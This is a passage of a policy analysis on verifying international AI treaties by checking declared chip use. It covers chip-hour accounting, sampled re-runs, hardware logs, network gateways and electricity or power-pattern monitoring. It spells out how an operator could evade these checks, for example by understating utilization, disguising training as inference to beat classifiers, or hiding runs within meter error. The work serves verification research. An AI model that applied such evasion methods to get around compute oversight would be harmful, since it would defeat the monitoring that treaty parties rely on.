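A state that diverts uranium leaves less of it in the store. If it enriches the uranium further, inspectors can measure the higher share of uranium-235 in a sample. A forbidden training run leaves no such trace. When it ends, every chip is still in its rack with the right serial number and can go back to answering customers' questions.

Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. The operator of a declared reactor can make plutonium in it from undeclared uranium, without diverting any declared material. But plutonium is a physical product that someone has to take out of the reactor and separate in another plant, whereas a training run produces a file.

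A declaration for AI therefore has to cover what chips are used for as well as which chips exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the owners and users of large clusters declare both which chips they have and what they run on them, including the model weights, code and data. The verifier would check that the declared work took place and followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer with its own data center might claim that 80% of its computing is inference and 20% is training, when the whole site is working on one large training run.

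### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors can use compute accounting to look for an undeclared run by checking whether the declared work was enough to keep the chips busy. If the chips were also doing something else, the declared work will seem to have taken too long.

The verifier counts in chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies usually bill their customers. The register gives the number of chips, and a meter on each server can show how long they were running. The next step is to work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

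**Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)**

Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 720 hours, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. The operator declares permitted work totaling 10^25 operations, and the verifier assumes that the chips achieved 50% of their peak:

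**10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 5.56 million chip-hours**

The declared work accounts for 77% of the chip-hours, leaving 1.64 million, or 23%, unexplained. At the same utilization, the chips could have done another 3 × 10^24 operations in that time, about as many as DeepSeek-V3's training took and three times the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

But the operator may have done nothing wrong. If the chips really achieved only 40% of their peak throughput, the declared work took 6.94 million chip-hours, or 96% of those available that month. Maintenance and restarts could easily account for the rest.

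| Utilization the verifier assumes | Chip-hours explained | Share of the month | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.94 million | 96% | 0.26 million |
| 45% | 6.17 million | 86% | 1.03 million |
| 50% | 5.56 million | 77% | 1.64 million |
| 60% | 4.63 million | 64% | 2.57 million |

The verifier could avoid the false alarm by assuming 40%. An operator whose engineers had reached 50% would then have 1.39 million chip-hours to spare, enough for 2.5 × 10^24 hidden operations, and the account would still look 96% complete. Everything the operator had declared about its permitted work would be true. In general, if the real utilization is higher than the assumed one, the operator can hide this share of the explained chip-hours:

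**Hidden share = 1 − (assumed utilization ÷ real utilization)**

Inspectors at a reprocessing plant face a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed diversions, but their uncertainty comes mostly from instruments they can test. Chip utilization depends on how well the operator's engineers do their job, and the operator knows the utilization rate long before the verifier does.

### How wide the margin is

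According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chip utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Large training runs are easier to check because developers commonly reach around 50% and have published many of their utilization figures. The verifier can compare a run with similar ones elsewhere or model how fast the hardware should be.

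Inference is harder to check. Demand rises and falls during the day, and a company may accept low utilization so that customers get quick answers. Suppose the 10,000 chips serve customers and the verifier assumes 10% utilization. If the operator handles the requests more efficiently and reaches 20%, it needs the chips for only half the month. Training at 40% utilization for the other half would use 5.2 × 10^24 operations.

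Even the number of operations in a training run is open to interpretation. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the usual six operations per parameter per token to eight. The chips then do a third more arithmetic to produce the same model, so both parties have to agree on which operations count.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier could help honest operators reach the assumed utilization, perhaps for a fee, since more efficient chip use would save them money. That would reduce false alarms, but in a US-Chinese agreement it would mean one country's engineers helping the other country's companies get more computation from their chips.

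The margin of error matters more as data centers grow. The example site from the chip inventory has 132,000 chips, which provide 95 million chip-hours a month. A training run of 10^24 operations at 40% utilization needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.7% of the month's total. Spread over a year, the run would take only 0.06% of the site's chip-hours, and no estimate of utilization is accurate enough to reveal a difference that small. Compute accounting could show that a large site had spent a fifth of its time on work it had not declared, but it could not enforce the draft treaty's limit at a site that size.

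### Re-running a sample of the work

The formula also relies on the declared operations being real, and an operator that needs to account for chip-hours could declare work that never took place. The verifier therefore needs to repeat some of the declared work.

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else needed to resume training. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from there, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of requests and compares the new answers with the original ones.

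If an operator fills the 23% gap in the example by reporting training that never happened, and the month's records are divided into 1,000 equal segments, about 230 segments are false. Re-running 20 segments at random gives a 99.5% chance of picking at least one false one. This takes 2% of the original computation, which about 200 chips could do in a month. Detecting a smaller fraud takes more checks, but the number does not grow with the size of the data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

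Sampling works because the verifier can check any entry and the operator cannot predict which ones it will choose. An agreement that relied on sampling therefore could not copy Article 4 of the Additional Protocol, which forbids systematic verification of what states declare.

The calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the test. Operators may try to fabricate records that pass without doing the computation they describe, or pad a declaration with pointless computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists countermeasures, such as making the starting weights and the order of the training data verifiably random, but leaves open which would be enough. Random ordering also does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

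The re-running also needs computers that both sides trust. The operator will not send its weights to a rival's data center, and the verifier will not trust a result from the operator's own machines. The usual answer is a small shared cluster, a kind of infrastructure that Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The verifier supplies the chips, guards them and runs the tests. The operator controls everything that leaves the building, watches the staff at work, searches them on the way out, and may need to block radio signals from the equipment. The verifier receives only a short agreed message, such as "pass" or "fail".

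### Getting the same answer twice

An honest re-run of AI training usually gives a slightly different result because computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders.

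The verifier can allow for small differences, but *ReplayAudit* (2026) warns that an operator could then make many small changes to a model, each within the tolerance, that add up to a large one. Several prototypes from the past year are instead designed to reproduce the computation exactly.

The most thorough example is a language model from the company Gensyn. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the sequence of the training data. Anyone can therefore repeat any step of the model's training on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. If the method were extended to Chinese chips, a treaty verifier could check work done on them without buying any. But matrix operations, which make up most of the work in AI, run several times slower with this method,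 and few companies would give up most of their computing power to make inspections easier. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 1.61 billion parameters compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

*ReplayAudit*, a system for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model, avoids some of that overhead by requiring exact results only when the hardware and software match. The provider seals records of the training as it happens, and the customer later has selected parts repeated. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has a similar purpose but also covers models that the provider wants to keep secret. The provider commits to hashes of its intermediate results, and a protected area of a chip repeats whichever block the customer picks.

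For inference, most of the variation comes from the random choice of each next token. *DiFR* (2025) removes it by having both parties use the same random seed, which makes a model's answers almost fully repeatable. The method already works on open-weight models, and a small case study used it to check companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B.

These tools mostly address the commercial worry that a provider will do less work than the customer paid for, or do it badly. A treaty verifier worries about undeclared work. Re-running the declared work can confirm every line of a declaration and still miss a training run that the operator left out. The verifier needs chip-hour accounting to find that omission, but still has to re-run declared work to check that the operations being counted are real.

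A failed check does not prove cheating either. *DiFR* mentions a bug in Anthropic's inference service that made its models perform worse for weeks before anyone detected it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete inspection system, notes that a cosmic ray flipping a bit could cause a mismatch. The checks will not deter cheating if operators can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but an agreement would not last long if every malfunction counted as a violation. The draft therefore proposes that the parties test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

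### Records kept by the chips

The most direct evidence of use would come from the chips themselves. Many already have secure boot, which is meant to ensure that they start only with approved system software. If that software needed the verifier's approval, the verifier could require each chip to keep a signed record of the code it ran and the data it used, so nobody would have to guess the chip's utilization.

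*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a secure processor next to each AI chip. Whenever the chip passes on an intermediate result, the processor attaches a receipt showing how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting weights gives the total computation used to produce it, even if the operator has described one long run as several short ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a log covering a million separate sources would take only about 30 megabytes. The log would also need entries for data from outside the cluster, because that data could contain the results of earlier, undeclared computation.

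A chip's records are reliable only if its security holds, and the operator being checked owns the chip and may come from the same country as its manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security features in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

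Existing features are useful for smaller jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested them in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that ran safety evaluations without exposing confidential material. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that certifying workloads for a treaty still needed research and development. On the H100 generation, which it examined, the protection did not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, and frontier training uses thousands of chips at once. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would protect multi-GPU jobs.

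A simpler approach uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that used nine such readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads. The method also depends on hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings.

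External electrical sensors avoid that dependence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used such a sensor to detect hidden training on a single GPU. However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power draw alone gives only a loose bound on how much computation took place.

### Watching the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so a verifier could also tap the cables between them, but the taps could keep only samples. At 100 gigabytes a second, a typical rate for connections between servers, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are about ten times faster, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the system. The verifier would also have to work out from the captured data whether the cluster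 ran only the declared program, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as "an unsolved problem".

Cankaya and colleagues would put the taps at the edge of the data center instead. All traffic in or out would pass through a gateway that computes hashes of it. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later require the operator to produce the data behind a random sample of them for checking in a secure facility. Because the operator has already committed to the hashes, it cannot rewrite the data in the meantime. Passive optical splitters send the same light signal to both parties, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

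The gateway is meant to keep a secretly trained model and its outputs from leaving unnoticed through the cables. It would not detect the training run directly, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, but they have so far published only a design.

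Scher and Thiergart favor the cruder measure of limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside. If the group served a model like Kimi K3 at the speed estimated earlier for H200s, its answers would total about a quarter of a megabyte a second, which would fit easily within a limit of one megabyte a second. At that limit, sending one full set of training updates for the same model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 65 days, but conventional training exchanges updates at every step.

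This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. A group of chips could also do a lot of training without any outside connection. For example, 128 H100s at 40% utilization would take about 23 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models.

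The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's report, also sees promise in chips that can only run inference. If such chips existed, inspectors could infer something about their use from an inventory, as they can with plutonium. Some companies already sell chips that specialize in inference. MIRI's *Summary* of the report says these are probably inefficient for pretraining, but that a determined state might use them for it anyway. To prevent this, designers would have to deliberately make the chips unable to train models.

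| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour accounting | Whether declared work could have filled the available time | Chip-hours are easy to count, but utilization estimates are rough |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work took place | Prototypes exist, but not a proven system for frontier models |
| Records kept by chips | What code and data each chip used | Some features are on sale, but probably not secure against a state |
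| Gateway at the network boundary | What entered and left the data center | Design only |
| Limits on bandwidth | Whether groups of chips could have trained together | Feasible with modified existing equipment |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read the operator's code and logs do not need to infer everything from outside. If that still leaves too much doubt, the parties can agree to switch the chips off, which inspectors can verify with confidence.

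### Work that is not AI

AI chips also work well for weather forecasting, drug discovery and physics simulations. An operator could declare unexplained chip-hours as this kind of work, so the verifier needs a way to check such declarations.

Some declared uses are easy to check. Anyone can confirm the result of cryptocurrency mining almost instantly without repeating the work. If a simulation saves its state at intervals, the verifier can re-run a random stretch, as with training. A public weather service may be willing to show its code. The scale of a claimed use can also be a sign that the claim is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors should be suspicious if an AI company says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather forecasting.

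An agreement could also require operators to move other work to ordinary processors. That would simplify inspections, because inspectors would otherwise need a separate method for each type of program and would have to add more as people found new uses for the chips. But it would be slow and expensive for many scientists, who bought GPUs because their programs run much faster on them.

Secret work is the hardest to check. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has more than 40,000 AMD chips that could also train AI models. The US government would not let Chinese inspectors re-run those simulations, no matter how secure the cluster was.

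### Keeping declared work secret

A list of chips reveals how much computing power a company has, but a declaration of use includes the weights and methods that its competitors most want, and may also include customers' private conversations. Re-running is possible only if the operator keeps records of what its models received and produced. If the 132,000-chip data center served Kimi K3 at the rate used above, the answers alone would come to about 22 terabytes a day. That is cheap to store for a site of this size, but customers may object to a company keeping their conversations so that a foreign government can check them.

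Nuclear inspectors can often check a sensitive process by measuring only what enters and leaves it. An AI verifier needs to know what the chips computed, because producing a permitted model or a prohibited one might use the same amount of electricity and involve similar network traffic.

Most designs therefore keep the declaration with the operator. The verifier holds hashes, chooses what to examine, and learns only whether what it examined passed. In the working draft, confidential data never leaves the data center, even in encrypted form, and the checks run in a sealed environment on site. The target cost is well below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

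A sensor or tap installed for inspection could also spy on the operator or sabotage its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends simple, open designs that both sides can examine, with each side taking apart a random sample of the devices. Even a one-word test result reveals something, and thousands of cleverly chosen tests could reveal a lot, so the operator would want to limit both the tests and the answers.

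This might satisfy companies, but armed forces are likely to want an exemption, like the nuclear one for naval reactor fuel. The nuclear exemption covers a known amount of uranium that the reactor gradually uses up, but computing does not use up a chip in the same way. If a state exempted 40,000 chips as fast as an H100 for weapons simulations, it could run them at 40% utilization and do about 1.2 × 10^26 operations every 90 days, more than a hundred times the draft treaty's limit on a training run.

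## Electricity as a measure of AI computation

Chip-hour accounting depends on a utilization figure that the operator knows better than the verifier. Measuring electricity partly avoids this problem, because no chip can compute without it and inspectors can measure it without relying on the operator's software. Electricity is also the closest thing AI has to a conserved quantity, since all the energy that enters a data center eventually leaves it, almost entirely as heat. Utilities already meter most of that energy for billing.

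### What a site meter shows

A 100-megawatt (MW) data center that runs steadily for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh). Inspectors could draw up an energy balance for it, much like the material balance for a nuclear plant:

**Energy reaching the servers = grid supply + on-site generation + net battery discharge − cooling and other overhead**

The first term is easy to measure accurately. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives an accuracy of up to 0.1% for billing meters where regional grids meet, and lists 0.2% and 0.5% as other common grades. The IAEA expects about the same accuracy from uranium accounts at enrichment plants.

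Meter readings can also be checked against one another, because the readings on the branches of a supply must add up to the reading upstream, apart from small losses. In data from the California Institute of Technology's campus, Parshall found that two meters with a rated accuracy of 0.5%, one on each side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

Cooling data provide a check that does not depend on the electricity meters. If water carries the heat away, inspectors can calculate:

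**Heat removed = water flow × 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree × temperature rise**

Removing 83 MW of heat takes about two tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. Inspectors could check the flow and temperature with meters and thermometers on a few large pipes. Heat measurements are typically off by a few percent, and some heat escapes through the air, so this check could reveal several megawatts of unmetered supply but not a few dozen extra chips.

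Inspectors can check a generator's output meter against its fuel use. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 10 MW for a day takes about 60,000 liters. Inspectors can work out diesel use from deliveries and tank levels, and gas turbine fuel use from the gas bill.

### What the meter misses

The utility's meter records only the electricity that comes from the grid. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2024 transmission line fault in Northern Virginia that caused data centers to move about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup systems. A similar fault in July 2026 took more than 3,000 MW off the grid. Utilities lost demand equivalent to thirty 100 MW data centers, although backup systems exist to keep servers running during such faults.

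Some data centers generate their own power all year round, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that bring-your-own-power policies may make this normal. Inspectors would therefore need a meter on every generator and battery as well as on the grid connection. They would also have to check the building for supply cables that bypass the meters.

One electricity meter may cover a whole campus or a building with many tenants. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that colocation companies, which rent out space for other firms' servers, often know little about the power use of individual racks. If the other tenants' demand is uncertain by 5 MW, the estimated number of AI chips is uncertain by about 3,000. A separate meter for each tenant would solve this. It is cheap to install in a new building but awkward to add to an old one.

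### From megawatts to chips

To convert a meter reading into chips, inspectors need two more figures. The first is how much power the site draws for each unit that reaches the servers, a ratio engineers call power usage effectiveness. The second is how much power a server uses per chip. If the ratio is 1.2 and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW), a 100 MW site can run at most:

**100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 1.4 kW) ≈ 59,500 chips at full power**

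A meter error of 0.5% on a 100 MW load is 500 kW, enough to power about 300 chips. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, those chips could do about 9 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, just under the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The meter is the most accurate part of this calculation. Mughees and colleagues use ratios between 1.1 and 1.2. At 1.1, the same site could run 64,900 chips, a difference 18 times the meter error. Inspectors could remove most of this uncertainty by also metering the supply to the servers.

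The power per chip varies more. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and newer chips draw more. An H100 server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans, and loses some energy converting the current. Parshall gives the rating of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kW, while Vercellino and colleagues cite a measured peak of 8.4 kW during AI training.

| Hardware | Server or rack power per chip | Chips that 100 MW can run |
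|---|---|---|
| H100, measured peak | 1.05 kW | 79,400 |
| H100, rated | 1.28 kW | 65,400 |
| Worked example | 1.4 kW | 59,500 |
| Nvidia B200, rated | 1.79 kW | 46,600 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 2.6–3.2 kW | 26,000–32,000 |

By Parshall's figures, a B200 has about 2.25 times the computing power of an H100, so the 46,600 B200s, though fewer in number, equal about 105,000 H100s. The same meter reading could therefore correspond to 65,000 or about 105,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which chips the building contains.

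The calculation also gives an upper limit only on the number of chips running at full power, and the building could hold many more. Vercellino and colleagues measured an average of 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 696 watts for one under a stress test, so nine idle chips draw less power than one under heavy load.

Electricity data work best as a check on a declared inventory. If the operator declares 55,000 chips of the type in the worked example, those chips can account for at most 92.4 MW. A reading of 100 MW would leave 7.6 MW unexplained, enough for about 4,500 undeclared chips. But if many of the declared chips are idle, undeclared ones could use the spare power without raising the total above 92.4 MW.

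Power readings are also useful if the parties agree to switch chips off. A sustained drop from 100 MW to 5 MW would show that most of the site had stopped. The remaining 5 MW could still power about 3,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in under ten days, so the verifier would have to account for that power or have it cut off too.

### From energy to operations

An agreement that limits training needs a count of operations. Inspectors can derive one from the power readings:

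**Operations = the integral over time of (power × operations per joule)**

A joule is the energy used by drawing one watt for one second. In the worked example, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and its share of the server draws 1,400 watts, which gives 2.9 × 10^11 operations per joule. Over 30 days, the servers at the 100 MW site use 2.16 × 10^14 joules and perform about 6 × 10^25 operations.

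On these assumptions, a training run at the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 operations takes about 1,170 MWh, including cooling. The site uses that much in less than 12 hours, and the run would account for 0.13% of its annual electricity use. One significant quantity of plutonium is a similar share, 0.1%, of the annual throughput of a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes a year. An electricity meter that read 0.5% low all year would miss enough energy for nearly four such training runs.

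Meter error therefore creates roughly the same problem for inspectors of large data centers as for inspectors of large reprocessing plants. Data center inspectors also have to know the number of operations per joule, which has no nuclear counterpart. The operator's choices determine that number, whereas the mass of a plutonium sample stays the same whatever the operator does with it.

Some of the variation comes from the hardware. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a B200 at about 2,250 trillion operations a second for 1,000 watts. At peak, that is about 60% more operations per joule than an H100 performs. A verifier with a reliable chip register can correct for this difference.

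Differences between workloads are harder to correct for. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) tested the B200 and its successor, the B300. On some image-recognition work, the B300 drew only 36–53% of its rated power and ran up to 5.6 times more slowly than the B200. On another image model, it drew 95–97% and ran faster than the B200. Two B300 servers with identical chips also differed by a factor of 2.1 in how quickly they began to answer a request, solely because one ran a development version of the inference software.

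Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation can vary on a single chip, an Nvidia A100. They repeated one type of calculation in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Number format accounted for a factor of 13.5, because more precise numbers need more circuitry. Input values accounted for almost another factor of two, because transistors use energy mainly when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches few of them.

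They then calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter would fail to rule out:

**Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Even if a verifier can confirm the number format of the declared work, the upper bound on hidden work was 116% of the chip's full capacity in that format. The bound can exceed 100% because an A100 computes twice as fast in some simpler formats. It combines worst cases that may not be able to occur together, so Kimpson and colleagues also built pairs of real runs that used the same total energy. One run in a pair contained undeclared computation worth up to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for that chip therefore lies between 41% and 116%, which is far too much for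 an agreement to allow.

The bound would tighten to 0.34 if the verifier re-ran the declared work on its own chips and also knew the clock speed of the operator's chips. No method of independently checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at around 1. Two further assumptions, about the type of hidden computation and the chip's overhead power, reduce the bound to 0.059.

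Nobody has worked out the equivalent bound for a whole facility. If the 0.059 figure also applied to the site with 59,500 chips, the unexplained capacity would be about 9 × 10^24 operations a month, nine times the draft treaty's limit on a training run. The measurements came from the chip's own sensor at an almost constant clock speed. A site meter would add uncertainty about cooling and power conversion, and an operator could vary the clock speed.

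### Recognizing training by its power pattern

Total energy is a poor guide to the amount of computation, but the pattern of power use over time can show whether the computation is training or inference. During inference, a model only passes data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. This sequence repeats throughout the run.

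Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier of on-chip readings using 117 GPU-hours of data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on ordinary workloads it had not seen before. When they trained it on any eight of the GPU models, it was at least 99.8% accurate on the ninth.

They then spent five rounds trying to defeat the classifier with 20 families of disguised training. When tested on a family left out of its training data, it averaged 95.2% accuracy, or 92.2% if they included disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. (Gargiulo and Kulp, whose study is described below, mistakenly give the average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, which is the accuracy across the whole collection.) Training spread over several GPUs, as all frontier training is, was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better.

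False alarms are a bigger obstacle than one would expect from these rates. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that contained no training. At that rate, if inspectors checked each of the 59,500 chips once while all of them were doing permitted work, they would get about 1,800 false alarms.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, because an operator could falsify the chip's own readings. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary use, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

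Another 680 traces contained training that the experimenters had disguised as inference in four ways. When they tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, it caught at least 99% of cases for three disguises and 48–88% for the hardest. Adding a check for the weight update raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. An operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same run, which would make the run harder to fit within the declared total. But all this evidence comes from one GPU. Inspectors would need access to the power cables of every server they wanted to monitor, and probably a continuous presence on site.

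Kimpson used the same kind of probe on an H200 but compared the current with recordings of the work the operator had declared, so the monitor needed no examples of training. In one day's test recordings, it detected all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one GPU, but the same rate across the example site would produce about 160,000 false alarms a day. The monitor can also fail without warning if the recordings of declared work are contaminated, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording sessions closely.

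One meter for a whole facility would avoid monitoring tens of thousands of chips separately. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the rhythm of a large training run in a site's power use. The chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or parts slow down, and the detector tracks it with a method physicists use to search for gravitational waves.

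In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. According to Parshall, about 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters, but they record every 15 minutes or every hour. Ordinary billing data are therefore far too coarse, though a suitable meter would not be unusual.

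Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm at various strengths. The detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute samples in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective strategy, a variant they tested separately, hid 73% of samples, but inspectors would watch for much longer than five minutes. After a day, the detector had caught 87% of runs that used this strategy, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

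| Study | Undisguised | Disguised | Cost of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: on-chip readings, nine GPU models | 97.6% | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest | Argued to be prohibitive at frontier scale |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: current probe, one H200 | 94–100% | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 28–69% slower training |
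| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated facility meter | At least 96% in five minutes | At least 87% in a day | 93–267% more computation for the two strongest |

The figure in the last row was measured in an experiment, but on a model of only 30 million parameters. The disguises did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. Even after the training settings were readjusted, the disguise that added less computation required 81% more. A state that badly wanted a secret model might accept that. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, needing 93% more computation is equivalent to waiting about seven months.

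The facility study's main weakness is that nobody has tested the detector on a real data center. The simulated training pattern follows published descriptions of how data centers behave, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference pattern themselves, and the detection rates depend on how much the two patterns differ. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of requests offline, also has a rhythm. Equipment that smooths a site's power to protect the grid could weaken the signal, so the meter should be between that equipment and the servers.

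Inspectors also can learn little about the size of a run from the rhythm. Any sign of training is a reason to investigate a site that has declared only inference. But if a site is permitted to train small models, inspectors expect to find the rhythm and need to know whether the run behind it exceeds 10^24 operations. They would have to estimate that from the energy total, and the number of operations per joule is uncertain.

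### What data centers already report

The European Union has the most developed reporting requirement. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and rules adopted in 2024, a data center with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report annual figures including its total energy use, the energy used by the computing equipment, water use and reused waste heat. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the site's power usage effectiveness, so an inspector with access to the reports would not have to assume the ratio of 1.2.

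The operator compiles these figures itself. An annual total would be the same whether the site ran at half power all year or at full power for six months. The reports do not include the number of AI chips at a site or what the chips computed. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt. The 2024 rules also keep the figures for individual sites confidential and provide for publishing only national and EU totals.

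A 500 kW threshold would be too high for an AI agreement. A site just below it could power about 350 chips at 1.4 kW each, enough for more than 4 × 10^24 operations in a year. The treaty draft's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 22 kW before cooling.

In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, tried to collect similar data from cryptocurrency miners by ordering them to report their electricity use under an emergency procedure. A mining company and a trade association sued, arguing that the agency had bypassed the normal public consultation. The agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was mainly about procedure, but AI companies may also resist reporting their electricity use. Vercellino and colleagues report that large cloud companies rarely disclose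 their facilities' electrical loads because they treat this information as a business secret.

Texas has gone further on backup power. A 2025 law requires large new electricity customers, generally those of 75 MW or more, to tell their utility about backup generators on the site. This information would help inspectors identify sites where grid meter readings are not enough, but it would not show how much the generators run.

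The EU's AI Act comes closest to linking energy with computation. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. If the two figures came from separate measurements, regulators could compare them and ask about an implausible number of operations per joule. But a developer that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources, in which case the energy figure is just the declared computation converted at an assumed efficiency.

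## Who would have to declare AI hardware

Under a treaty the state makes the declaration, but it gets most of the information from companies, universities and other declarants. A government can telephone each of ten declarants, but it needs a bureaucracy to handle ten thousand, and some of their answers will be wrong even if nobody is cheating.

### Nuclear sites and their operators

According to the IAEA, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities". These locations hold only small amounts of nuclear material, such as uranium for radiation shielding. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports a similar workload for 2025, with nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than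 24,000 seals checked.

IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per place, over two or three visits. The agency's regular safeguards budget is roughly €160 million a year, or about €11,000 per field day, though it also pays for laboratories, equipment and analysts in Vienna.

By the IAEA's count, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in mid-2025 had a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. Nearly all the nuclear facilities to inspect are therefore in the other 92 states.

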